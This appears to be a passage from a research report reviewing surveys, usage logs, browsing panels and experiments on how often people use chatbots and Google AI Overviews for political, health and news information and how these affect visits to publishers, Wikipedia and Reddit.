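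Estimates from surveys about politics in general vary much more. In March 2026, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found that roughly 56% of US adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that about 44% do so at least occasionally. A Rainey Center poll described in the newsletter post *Voters are using AI to fact check* found that 9% of voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Verasight listed activities such as checking something seen online, and people may recall more when a list prompts them. Respondents may also not think of checking a viral post as learning about politics.

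People's plans to use chatbots are a poor guide to their actual use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reported in May 2026 that 15% of 1,892 registered voters were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That is almost twice the 8% of adults who were doing so in Pew's October survey, although registered voters are probably more interested in candidates than adults in general. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% expected to use Google Search, which may show them an AI summary whether they want one or not. Pew's 8% does not include those encounters.

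### Britain from 2024 to 2026

The main British figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

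The question was broader than that description. It covered any information or advice on "UK current affairs or political issues", including the election, that chatbot users had sought in the past four weeks. A person who had asked a chatbot only about the cost of living would have said yes. The 13% is therefore not evidence that British voters in 2024 were more likely to use chatbots for election information than Americans in 2026.

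The survey also contains a rare test of wording. Luettgau and colleagues showed the same people a list of sources and asked which they had used to find out about politics or current affairs over the same four weeks. Only 9% chose AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 29% for internet search. The two questions therefore produced figures of 9% and 13% for nearly the same behavior.

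In 2026, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen asked 2,137 UK adults a similar question about sources (*How AI is shaping elections*). They found that 20.3% used chatbots for political information and 24.6% got it from Google's AI Overviews. They suggest that chatbot use may have more than doubled since 2024, but note that the samples differ.

The samples differ greatly. In the 2026 sample, 93% had used a chatbot and about 73% used one at least weekly. Simon and colleagues put weekly use of AI tools at 51% across six countries, including the UK. If political use rises in proportion to weekly use, the 20.3% figure would fall to about 14% at 51% weekly use. This rough correction suggests growth from 9% to nearer 14% than 20%.

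Two more surveys preceded the British elections of May 7, 2026. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes a poll of 2,005 UK adults for the think tank Demos in the final week of the campaign. Lepper's *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (2026) reports that one in five had used an AI service to find out about the elections. The services named in the poll included Google's AI Overviews, so the figure covers more than the chatbots Pew asked about.

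Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026) found in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that 71% of respondents never used chatbots for anything related to the Scottish Parliament election. Up to 29% did, more than three times the American figure. The survey's response scale recorded occasional use, which probably explains much of the difference. About one in ten had used a chatbot to research party policies, learn about candidates or check claims.

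The surveys agree more closely on how many people wanted AI's help deciding how to vote. The share was about 3% of adults in the US, 4.5% in the UK sample of Yousefi and colleagues, and 7% in Scotland. Asking for help with a vote is a specific and memorable act, so it leaves less room for interpretation than "political information". The share could grow, since 14% of the UK sample were open to using AI this way in future, but the American experience with stated plans is a reason to discount that figure.

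Age differences in these surveys seem to come mostly from whether people use chatbots at all. In Scotland, nearly 90% of people over 65 never used one for the election, while 25% of those aged 25 to 34 did so often or very often. Yousefi and colleagues found no significant age differences in political use in a sample where almost everyone had already used a chatbot. If that pattern holds generally, older voters will begin asking chatbots about elections as they start using them for other things.

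### Little evidence on public services

There is little survey evidence on the use of chatbots for public services. None of these surveys measures how many people ask a chatbot how to claim a benefit, file a tax return or renew a permit. The closest figure is from Pew, which found that 3% of adults had asked a chatbot about voter registration, polling places or voting by mail.

Existing survey categories would hide much of this use. Luettgau and colleagues offered "legal or financial advice" as one topic, but a question about housing benefit could fit under that, practical matters or political issues. A survey could fill this gap cheaply by naming a few common tasks and asking whether people then checked the government's own site. Such questions resemble health questions in that people want a rule applied to their own case and may have trouble reaching an official who can do it. This similarity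 is a reason to expect substantial use, but the use still needs to be measured.

### Health, news and elections compared

Pew's three 2026 surveys allow the fairest comparison of usage levels, because each gives the share of chatbot users who use chatbots for the subject it covers.

| Subject and date | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Health, any of eight reasons, June | about 67% | 34% |
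| Health, causes of symptoms only, June | 50% | 25% |
| News, February | 27% | 13% |
| Elections, October | 15% | 8% |

The 67% is higher because respondents could say yes to any of eight items, but the figure for the single item on symptoms is still nearly twice the figure for news. The election figure is lower because it covers one set of elections at one moment, whereas the other questions ask whether people ever do these things.

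Use of AI for health information rose by 12 percentage points in 23 months on KFF's measure, or about 6 points a year. Use of AI for news in the US also rose by 6 points, from 9% to 15%, in the year to August 2026. News use is growing faster in proportion because it started lower. Extending the proportional growth rates would put news use above health use within a few years, while extending the point increases would keep the gap constant. For elections, no two surveys have used the same question with comparable samples, so there is no growth rate to extend.

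The stakes don't follow the order of the levels. A wrong answer about a drug dose can injure someone within hours, though a pharmacist or doctor may catch the mistake. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting until the next election. The 3% of adults who want help choosing could decide a close race, but only if the answers push most of them in the same direction. The harm a patient suffers from a wrong health answer doesn't depend on the answers other people get.

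## Usage records, browsing panels and referral traffic

Researchers can observe some AI use directly instead of asking people to remember it. Chatbot companies log messages, panel members let researchers record their browsing, publishers count visits to their sites, and anyone can run test searches to see when an AI answer appears. These records suggest that people open the sources behind an AI answer much less often than they say in surveys. Even combined, the records don't measure the full share of public knowledge that passes through AI, because chatbot companies can't see what their users read elsewhere and publishers can't see readers who never visit their sites.

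### What people ask ChatGPT

The most detailed public account of chatbot logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the messages into 24 topics and didn't read them themselves. Deming explains in his newsletter, forklightning, that they classified single messages rather than whole conversations because many people keep one endless conversation that jumps between subjects. They also gave the model the ten messages before each one, since a single message often makes little sense alone.

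The category "seeking information" consists of three of the 24 topics: specific facts, products to buy, and recipes. Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) reports that this category grew from 14% to 24% of messages between July 2024 and July 2025. According to forklightning, work and personal messages were about equally common in June 2024, and over the next year work messages grew 3.4-fold and personal messages grew eightfold. Total messages therefore grew nearly sixfold, and messages seeking information grew about tenfold. At 2.6 billion messages a day, 24% is about 620 million.

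This category is a poor match for public knowledge. OpenAI's published instructions to the classifier list a question about current conflicts in the Middle East under specific facts, along with a request to identify a song from its lyrics. Health advice and tutoring both fall under "practical guidance", and a question about the causes of the French Revolution counts as tutoring. A request for a summary of the theory of relativity counts as writing. The classifier has no separate topic for news or elections, so we can't tell from the published shares how much ChatGPT is used for either.

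A second classification gives a much higher figure. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages were "asking", which means seeking information or advice rather than requesting a piece of work or expressing a feeling. People probably learn something about the world from between 24% and 49% of messages.

The boundaries between topics are also uncertain. Thoughtful Technologist's critical blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the researchers checked the classifier on only 149 conversations, and that human raters often disagreed about the topic. Their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact 24% figure. It matters less for the trend, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes every month is unlikely to produce a ten-point rise by itself.

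OpenAI has continued the series with samples of 100,000 messages a month. The samples exclude business accounts, users who say they are under 18 and users who have opted out of having their messages used for training (OpenAI, 2026). The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 1 billion and reports that practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the leading uses. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it, where "asking" remains the largest category.

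OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Chatbot use can therefore keep growing even after the number of users stops growing.

### Company figures on health questions

OpenAI publishes more about health than about any other subject of public knowledge. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked about it every week, and more than 40 million people asked every day. Unlike the health surveys, these figures let us estimate roughly how often people ask. If 200 million people ask in a given week and 40 million on a given day, the average person in that group asks on 1.4 days a week.

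The number of people asking has grown since then. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports that 230 million people a week were asking about health and wellness in the same month, though that is probably a wider definition than healthcare. In July, *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a company figure of more than 300 million. Most of this increase seems to come from growth in ChatGPT's total audience, since 230 million was about 29% of 800 million users and 300 million would be about 30% of a billion.

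Neither percentage is comparable with KFF's 29% for monthly use, because KFF's figure is a share of all American adults, including those who never use AI. "Health and wellness" could also cover questions that few survey respondents would think of as health information. The general classifier, for example, puts a question about shaping eyebrows under the same topic as one about physical illness.

The logs contain one figure close to public services, a neglected subject. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that users ask between 1.6 million and 1.9 million questions about health insurance a week. Even if each question came from a different person, those people would make up less than 1% of those who ask about healthcare in a week.

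### What people do after a Google search

Browsing panels can follow a person from one site to another, which company logs can't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. The software recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. On April 10 and 11, the researchers loaded the same searches again to see which produced an AI Overview and which sources it cited. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

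| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining visits, people searched again or went to a site that wasn't on the page.

The 1% figure is much lower than people's own reports suggest. In the six-country survey of 2025, a third of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often click through. If "often" meant only half the time, that third alone would produce clicks on about 17% of AI answers. The panel recorded clicks on about 9%, even counting clicks on ordinary results. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers matched only the first three cited sources, and a phone may show none of them until the user asks for more. But the main reason is probably that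 people overstate how often they click, as the Reuters Institute suspected.

Loading the searches again weeks later introduces two more errors. A news story that someone clicked on March 3 may have dropped off the results page by April 10, and the click would count as a visit to an unrelated site, making people appear to click less than they did. Google may also have added or removed an AI Overview in the meantime, which probably makes pages with and without one look more alike than they were.

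AI Overviews appear more often on long searches and full questions, and people may click less after such searches anyway, so the difference between 8% and 15% doesn't by itself show that AI Overviews reduce clicking. Chapekis and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits, and the difference remained. Their estimates imply that the odds of a click are about 48% lower with an AI Overview for a one-word search, but only about 27% lower for a six-word question that contains a noun and a verb. The link is thus weaker for the searches most likely to bring up an AI Overview, although the separate effect of phrasing a search as a question is uncertain.

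The panel also helps estimate two terms of the accounting that surveys measure badly. One is *f*, the number of occasions per person. The 647 people in the model made 68,879 distinct searches, or about 106 each in the month. If AI Overviews appeared in 18% of those searches, the average searcher saw them four or five times a week.

The panel gives only wide limits for *e*, the fraction of occasions on which the person stops at the AI answer. People ended the session on 26% of visits, and on about 91% they opened neither a result nor a cited source. The true value probably lies between these figures, since some people who searched again had accepted the first answer and others had rejected it. Even the lower limit is rough, because the researchers counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds, which could mean glancing at a text message.

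An older panel shows how people's searching changes after they take up a chatbot. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht of 2,041 Americans in Comscore's desktop browsing data who began using a chatbot weekly in its first year. Their use of search engines didn't change for about five months, then declined to 21.7% below the average before adoption. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady.

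Those early adopters were using the chatbots of 2023, so the size of the decline may not apply now. The delay still suggests that measuring a new AI product's effect within a few weeks of its launch could understate it. Because people kept using search engines to find websites, total searches understate how much they had switched to chatbots for answers to their questions.

### When Google shows an AI answer

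Test searches measure how often Google offers an AI answer, whether or not anyone reads it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, using a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches wouldn't affect the result. An AI Overview appeared on 13.7% of the searches overall, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

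The 13.7% comes from trending searches, an unusual selection in which half the searches were about sports and only 7.6% were questions. It therefore doesn't show that AI Overviews have become rarer since the panel's 18% a year earlier. If questions made up a fifth of searches, the same rates for questions and other searches would give an average of about 20%. That is close to the fifth of results pages that UCLA Anderson Review reports, but any overall figure depends on what people search for.

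The rates also differ by subject. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 7.5% of searches about politics, 9.6% of those about law and government, 26.6% of those about health and 39.9% of those about science. They see signs of undisclosed editorial decisions by Google, which says it limits AI answers on sensitive topics. Some of the difference may reflect wording, since a trending political search is often just a politician's name. The health figure rests on only 278 searches, and Hu and colleagues, whose work Chapekis and colleagues cite, found a much higher rate of 84% for searches about baby care and pregnancy.

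Google shows AI answers for major events despite its caution about breaking news. The rate rose to 32.1% on April 2, the day of the Artemis II launch, and was 22.3% on the day of heavy searching about the Oscars. Both events were scheduled, so there were plenty of background articles to summarize. Elections are also scheduled, and if Google treated election day the same way, voters would see far more AI answers than the average for politics suggests.

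Google has also extended AI Overviews to new kinds of searches. Semrush, a company that tracks search results, found that 91.3% of the searches that brought up an AI Overview in January 2025 were requests for information. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the share had fallen to 57.1% by October, while the share of searches for a particular website had grown from under 1% to about 10%.

Xu and colleagues had a language model split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 4.1% contradicted a source or rested on sources that disagreed, and 7.0% didn't appear in the sources. On average, an AI Overview contained about 13 claims, including between one and two that its sources didn't support.

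An unsupported claim may still be true. The researchers couldn't check posts and videos on social platforms, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram are among the five sites that AI Overviews cite most often. Some of the unsupported claims may have come from there. The automated checking seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts.

Sources that Google cites in AI Overviews scored higher for credibility than the ordinary results on the same page (0.73 compared with 0.61, where 1 is the highest score). But answers that cited more credible sources weren't reliably more faithful to them. A reader who sees a respected newspaper among the citations therefore can't assume that it supports each sentence, and the panel data suggest that hardly anyone opens the page to check.

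### Visits to publishers and searches without a click

Publishers have the most direct evidence that people are reaching their sites less often through search. Fang, citing the Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions* report for 2026, reports that Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025. Xu and colleagues report a smaller drop, from a survey of premium publishers by the trade association Digital Content Next. The median decline over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10% from a year earlier, and twice as many publishers reported declines as gains.

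Some of the most quoted losses in search traffic are measured from a date before AI answers existed. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. ChatGPT came out seven months into that period, and Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024. Over roughly the same three years, search's share of *The New York Times*'s traffic fell from almost 44% to 36.5%. This share can fall without any loss of visits from search if more readers come directly or through an app.

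The panel data can be used to estimate how much of the one-third fall AI Overviews could explain. If AI Overviews appeared on 18% of searches and caused the whole difference between the 15% and 8% click rates, they would reduce clicks on ordinary results by about 8% overall, a quarter of the fall that publishers reported. An experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found a 38% loss of clicks where AI Overviews appear, which would imply an overall reduction of about 7%. Both estimates are too high in one respect, because Google already showed AI Overviews in November 2024, and only their spread after that date could contribute to the following year's decline.

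The estimate could also be too low, because AI Overviews became more common during 2025, some publishers depend on the questions that trigger them, and people who ask a chatbot make no Google search. But if their effect on each search stayed the same, AI Overviews would have had to appear on about 70% of searches to cause a one-third fall on their own, so other causes must have played a large part.

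Zero-click searches, which end without the user opening any result, are more common than the fall in visits might suggest. SparkToro, a market research company, analyzed browsing data from Similarweb and estimated that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Most of that share can't be due to AI, though it is often quoted as a measure of AI's effect. If AI Overviews appear on a fifth of results pages, they can account for at most 20 of the 68 percentage points, even if nobody who saw one ever clicked.

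The 68% zero-click rate and Pew's click rates don't form a series either. Pew's panelists clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview, which would put the zero-click rate well above 68% if the two measures were the same. But Pew counted each visit to a results page, so a person who returned to the page or refined a search added more than one visit. It also put clicks it couldn't match in a separate category.

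### Why falling visits don't measure AI's share

The number of visits a publisher gets from search is the product of three numbers: how many searches people make on its subjects, how often its pages appear prominently in the results, and how often people click on them when they appear there. If all three fall by about 13%, visits fall by a third. AI answers on the results page mainly affect the click rate, and chatbots reduce the number of searches, but both numbers can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

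A publisher's visitor count can fall for several reasons, and the cause can't be identified from the count. Google can change its ranking so that a forum or a shop takes the place of a newspaper, which then loses visits even though people click as much as before. People may also search for less news because they get it from social video, and others have lost interest in the news.

Google has shown extracts and other direct answers on its results pages for more than a decade, so many searches, such as those for a football score or the weather, don't require a click. When an AI answer replaces one of these extracts, the share of information that people get through AI rises but no publisher loses a visit. Falling traffic can therefore understate AI's share as well as overstate it.

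The causes of the decline are difficult to separate. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that searches without an AI Overview also lost 41% of their clicks on ordinary results in a year, according to UCLA Anderson Review, and the reason is unclear. People may have become used to reading answers on the page and stopped scrolling even where there is no AI answer. Google may also have filled those pages with more advertising or other features. AI would be responsible for more of the decline than the pages with AI Overviews suggest if the first explanation is right, and for less if the second is.

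Visits that chatbots send to publishers aren't a good measure of AI's share either. A publisher sees a referral only when the user opens a link, so the count leaves out users who were satisfied with the answer. Some apps also don't pass on where a visitor came from, so the publisher's software may list the visit as direct. If chatbots gave more complete answers, they could send fewer visits while supplying more of what people know. Growth in chatbot referrals is evidence that more people use chatbots, but estimating a share of knowledge from it requires knowing how often users click.

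Google disputes that the traffic it sends to websites has collapsed. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that the volume of clicks was "relatively stable" and that reports of steep declines relied on "flawed methodologies". Google also says that the quality of these clicks has improved.

Total clicks can stay stable even if publishers lose many of theirs. If people used to click after 40 of every 100 searches and now click after 32, the total stays the same as long as they make 25% more searches. Clicks may also have moved from news sites to shops, forums or video. The quality of clicks can improve as AI's role grows, because an AI answer satisfies people who would have glanced at a page and left, while those who still click want to read more. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing clicks by type of site and by whether an AI answer appeared.

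A change in Britain could help explain why so few people click on cited sources. On June 3, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to credit publishers with clear links in its AI answers and to let them keep their content out of Google Search's AI features. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Google has up to nine months to comply. A British browsing panel that covered the months before and after the change could show whether people ignore the links because they are hard to see or because they already have their answer.

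## Experiments on whether AI answers replace visits to sources

To measure substitution, researchers need to know what people do after the same kind of search when no AI answer appears. The best experiment so far suggests that a Google AI Overview prevents a visit to an outside website in about one in five searches where it appears. A study of Wikipedia also found losses, studies of chatbot users gave mixed results, and Reddit seems to have gained.

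### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,065 Americans who said Google was their main search engine and Chrome their only browser. Each installed an extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 396 people to see Google's usual results. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It redirected the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

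The extension detected when Google had produced an overview, even when it hid the overview from the user, so Agarwal and Sen could compare those searches with the overview shown and hidden. As a check, they compared the two groups on searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing, and found that both clicked about equally often. More than 95% of people in these groups noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, so few can have adjusted their behavior to suit the study.

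The first draft reported a 38% loss of clicks and a 33% rise in zero-click searches. Agarwal and Sen give these figures as 39.8% and 34.5% in a later summary for the website ProMarket. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, reports the rates underlying the later figures.

| Searches that trigger an AI Overview | Overview hidden | Overview shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on outside websites per search | 0.62 | 0.37 | −39.8% |
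| Searches without such a click | 54% | 73% | +34.5% |

Both percentages are relative to the group without overviews. Relative to the group with overviews, the same result would be a 68% rise in clicks when the extension hides the overviews. The 34.5% relative rise in zero-click searches equals 19 percentage points.

Of every 100 searches with an AI Overview, 73 end without a visit to an outside website, but about 54 would have ended that way without the overview. This 19-point difference is the best available measure of substitution. It means the overview replaces a visit in only about a quarter of the searches that end without one.

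In Pew's browsing panel, clicks on ordinary results were 47% less common on pages with an AI Overview. The experiment suggests that the overviews themselves, rather than the kinds of searches that trigger them, caused most of that gap.

Overviews appeared on 41% of searches in the experiment, more than twice the 18% in Pew's panel ten months earlier. Across all searches, with or without an overview, the first draft reports 0.52 clicks per search for people who saw Google's usual results and 0.64 for those with overviews hidden, a fall of 19%. With a similar effect per overview, the fall would be 7% at the 18% rate in Pew's panel. A little of the 19% is probably chance, since the groups also differed slightly on searches that triggered no overview.

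Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. When an overview appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. Moving overviews down might not restore the clicks, though, because Google may place them lower on searches where people want a particular website. According to PPC Land, the effect was clear for searches seeking information, which made up 71% of the total, but not distinguishable from zero for searches aimed at a purchase or a particular site.

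### Satisfaction and the quality of clicks

People were as satisfied with Google without AI Overviews as with them. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) cites a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues that also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users. But a general rating after two weeks can miss small benefits. Someone who saved ten seconds on each of a few dozen searches may not remember it when choosing between a 4 and a 5.

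Google says that the clicks people still make are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they opened, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they went back to the search results.

Google also argues that people search more when they get AI answers. In the first draft, people who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and those who didn't made about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On searches that trigger an overview, people who saw overviews clicked through to outside websites about 16 times each and those who didn't about 24, so any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks.

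The AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. Their ratings were also about a point lower on all three questions. This part of the experiment is weaker because many people in the group removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the average ratings would have been even lower if everyone had stayed. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, which gives more clicks per search than counting each follow-up question separately. People who choose AI Mode themselves may like it better.

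The experiment's main limitation is that its participants were paid volunteers who search often on a desktop computer, and they may differ from the public. The extension also couldn't record searches on phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, had registered a plan before the trial to recruit about 1,500 people, but they recruited fewer. This hardly matters for the main result, since they had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks. But it leaves small effects, such as any change in ad clicks, uncertain.

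### Wikipedia before and after the American launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how traffic to one large source changed when Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. They couldn't run a randomized experiment, so they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

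Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan first matched 499,927 English Wikipedia articles with German articles on the same subjects, and 530,873 with French ones. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries that didn't get AI Overviews until 2025. The researchers used the Wikimedia Foundation's monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines to compare the five months before the US launch of AI Overviews with the eight months from May to December 2024.

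| Average monthly search visits per article | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The change in German visits serves as an estimate of how English visits would have changed without AI Overviews. English visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives 94.5%, so English visits fell by about 5.45% relative to German ones. The same calculation with the French articles gives a fall of 4.82%. Comparing only English visits before and after AI Overviews would have given an estimated loss of 15.7%, about three times as large.

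Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. The estimate doesn't include other pages those visitors would have opened by following links within Wikipedia.

The method works only if English and German visits would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. Five months of earlier data can't show whether visits to the two editions usually change differently over summer and autumn. The second half of 2024 was also unusual, with a European football championship in Germany, an Olympics in Paris and a presidential election in the United States, all of which could have affected searches in one language more than the other.

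The study includes several tests of this assumption. A pretend launch date in March produced no effect, which is reassuring. But some of the monthly differences between the languages before the launch were larger than chance would explain. The result is also only modestly robust to unrelated monthly shifts after the launch. It would not be statistically significant if those shifts were more than about 40% as large as the biggest one before the launch for German, or 35% for French.

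The estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a fall of 16.53% when they used Japanese articles as the comparison and ended the data in July 2024, before AI Overviews reached Japan. English visits fell by about 15% in this comparison too, but Japanese visits rose slightly, while German and French visits fell. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 15% from the same study.

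### How a 40% loss and a 5% loss fit together

The experiment measured the loss of clicks when an overview appears, while the Wikipedia study averaged over all search visits, including those from people who never saw one. An illustration shows how the two results could fit together. Suppose that 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits come from the United States, that 90% of them come through Google, and that each overview cuts clicks by 39.8%. If *p* is the share of those Google searches on which an overview appears, then:

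0.40 × 0.90 × *p* × 0.398 = 0.0545

This gives *p* = 38%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Implied share of searches with an overview |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| English visits fell by 4.82%, as against French | 34% |
| Overviews reached 60% of readers from mid-August 2024 | 30% |
| Each overview cut clicks to Wikipedia by only 20% | 76% |
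| English visits fell by 16.53%, as against Japanese | 115% |

A share of 38% is twice what Pew's panel recorded in March 2025, but it is plausible because people usually reach Wikipedia through searches for information, which trigger overviews more often than other searches. The 115% is impossible, so either the Japanese comparison exaggerates the loss or some of the other assumptions are badly wrong. The earlier estimate of 15% has the same problem. This is a good reason to prefer the German and French results.

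Several of the assumptions could be wrong. On August 15, 2024, Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, including the United Kingdom and India, where many people read English Wikipedia (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*). The 60% in the table is a guess at the effect of that expansion. Articles that also exist in German may have a smaller share of American readers than English Wikipedia as a whole, which would raise the implied figure.

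The 39.8% figure is probably the least secure assumption, because it comes from desktop searches in 2026 that led to many kinds of websites. A summary can easily replace Wikipedia's short factual articles, but AI Overviews also cite Wikipedia often, which could restore some visits. The calculation therefore shows that the two studies are compatible, but not how often overviews appeared in 2024.

### Chatbots and web searching

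To study chatbots, researchers have mostly had to compare early adopters with later ones. In the study by Padilla and colleagues, early adopters eventually cut their web searches by 21.7%. UCLA Anderson Review reports that page requests to the smallest sites fell by 41.8%, while the 500 largest sites saw no significant decline. If this pattern still holds, a count of visits to well-known publishers would miss much of the substitution.

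Shi and colleagues studied a later period, from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT could search the web. They followed 1,008 American households that began to use it regularly. In the first four weeks, these households made about 9 more searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo than expected from the comparison group. After twenty weeks they made about 14 fewer, a fall of 39% from their earlier average. The early rise points to a weakness in this kind of study. People may start using a chatbot when a new job or project gives them a lot to look up, and some of the later decline may come from the project ending.

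A better test became possible on February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's Gemini. On average, the change had no measurable effect on conventional searches, with a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week either way. Households that had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a 36% drop, while heavier searchers showed no clear change.

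The 36% figure needs caution because ChatGPT use in those households rose by only about 0.11 sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches. The real rise in use may have been larger, since the records capture few conversations by people without an account. Even so, the average result of no detectable change is safer to use.

Shi and colleagues also found that people opened an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that never required a website, such as rewriting an email, so the difference doesn't measure substitution, but it does suggest that websites will lose visits when people move a question from Google to ChatGPT. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's web searches had reached a fifth of Google's volume.

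### Why Reddit gained

Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit. Google excludes adult Reddit communities from AI Overviews but not from ordinary search results, so the researchers compared 34,329 adult communities with 70,683 others. After Google expanded AI Overviews in August 2024, daily comments in the communities that overviews could cite rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%.

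The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 a day in the average general community and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the average adult one. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect by subtracting one change from the other, so more than a quarter of it comes from the decline in adult communities, which may have had other causes. If they had taken the ratio of the proportional changes, as in the Wikipedia study, the estimated rise would have been about 22%. Comments also differ from visits, because most people who read a discussion never write in it.

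Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wikipedia to what people want from each site. A summary can fully answer a question about which city is hosting the Olympics, but someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may prefer to read many people's accounts. In their data, communities built around opinions and experience gained 2.3 times as many comments as those built around facts. These gains are counts, not percentages, so part of the difference may reflect how busy the communities already were.

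Another explanation, from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, is that AI Overviews can make Reddit more visible. Reddit is among the sites that the overviews cite most, but it seldom ranks near the top of ordinary results, where Wikipedia already appeared.

The gain may not last. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the increase in comments in experience-based communities disappeared, although some of the increase in commenters remained. People who can ask the search engine follow-up questions may have less need to read a discussion.

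### The contrast with news aggregators

Earlier research on news aggregators, which list headlines and short extracts from many publishers, mostly found that they increased publishers' traffic (Zhang and colleagues summarize the main studies). Athey, Mobius and Pál found that news consumption fell by about 20% after Google News closed in Spain in December 2014. Chiou and Tucker studied a period when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and concluded that the aggregator's extracts had been sending readers to news sites. From October 2014, publishers in Germany had to opt in to longer extracts. Calzada and Gil found smaller effects there, with losses concentrated among outlets that did not opt in.

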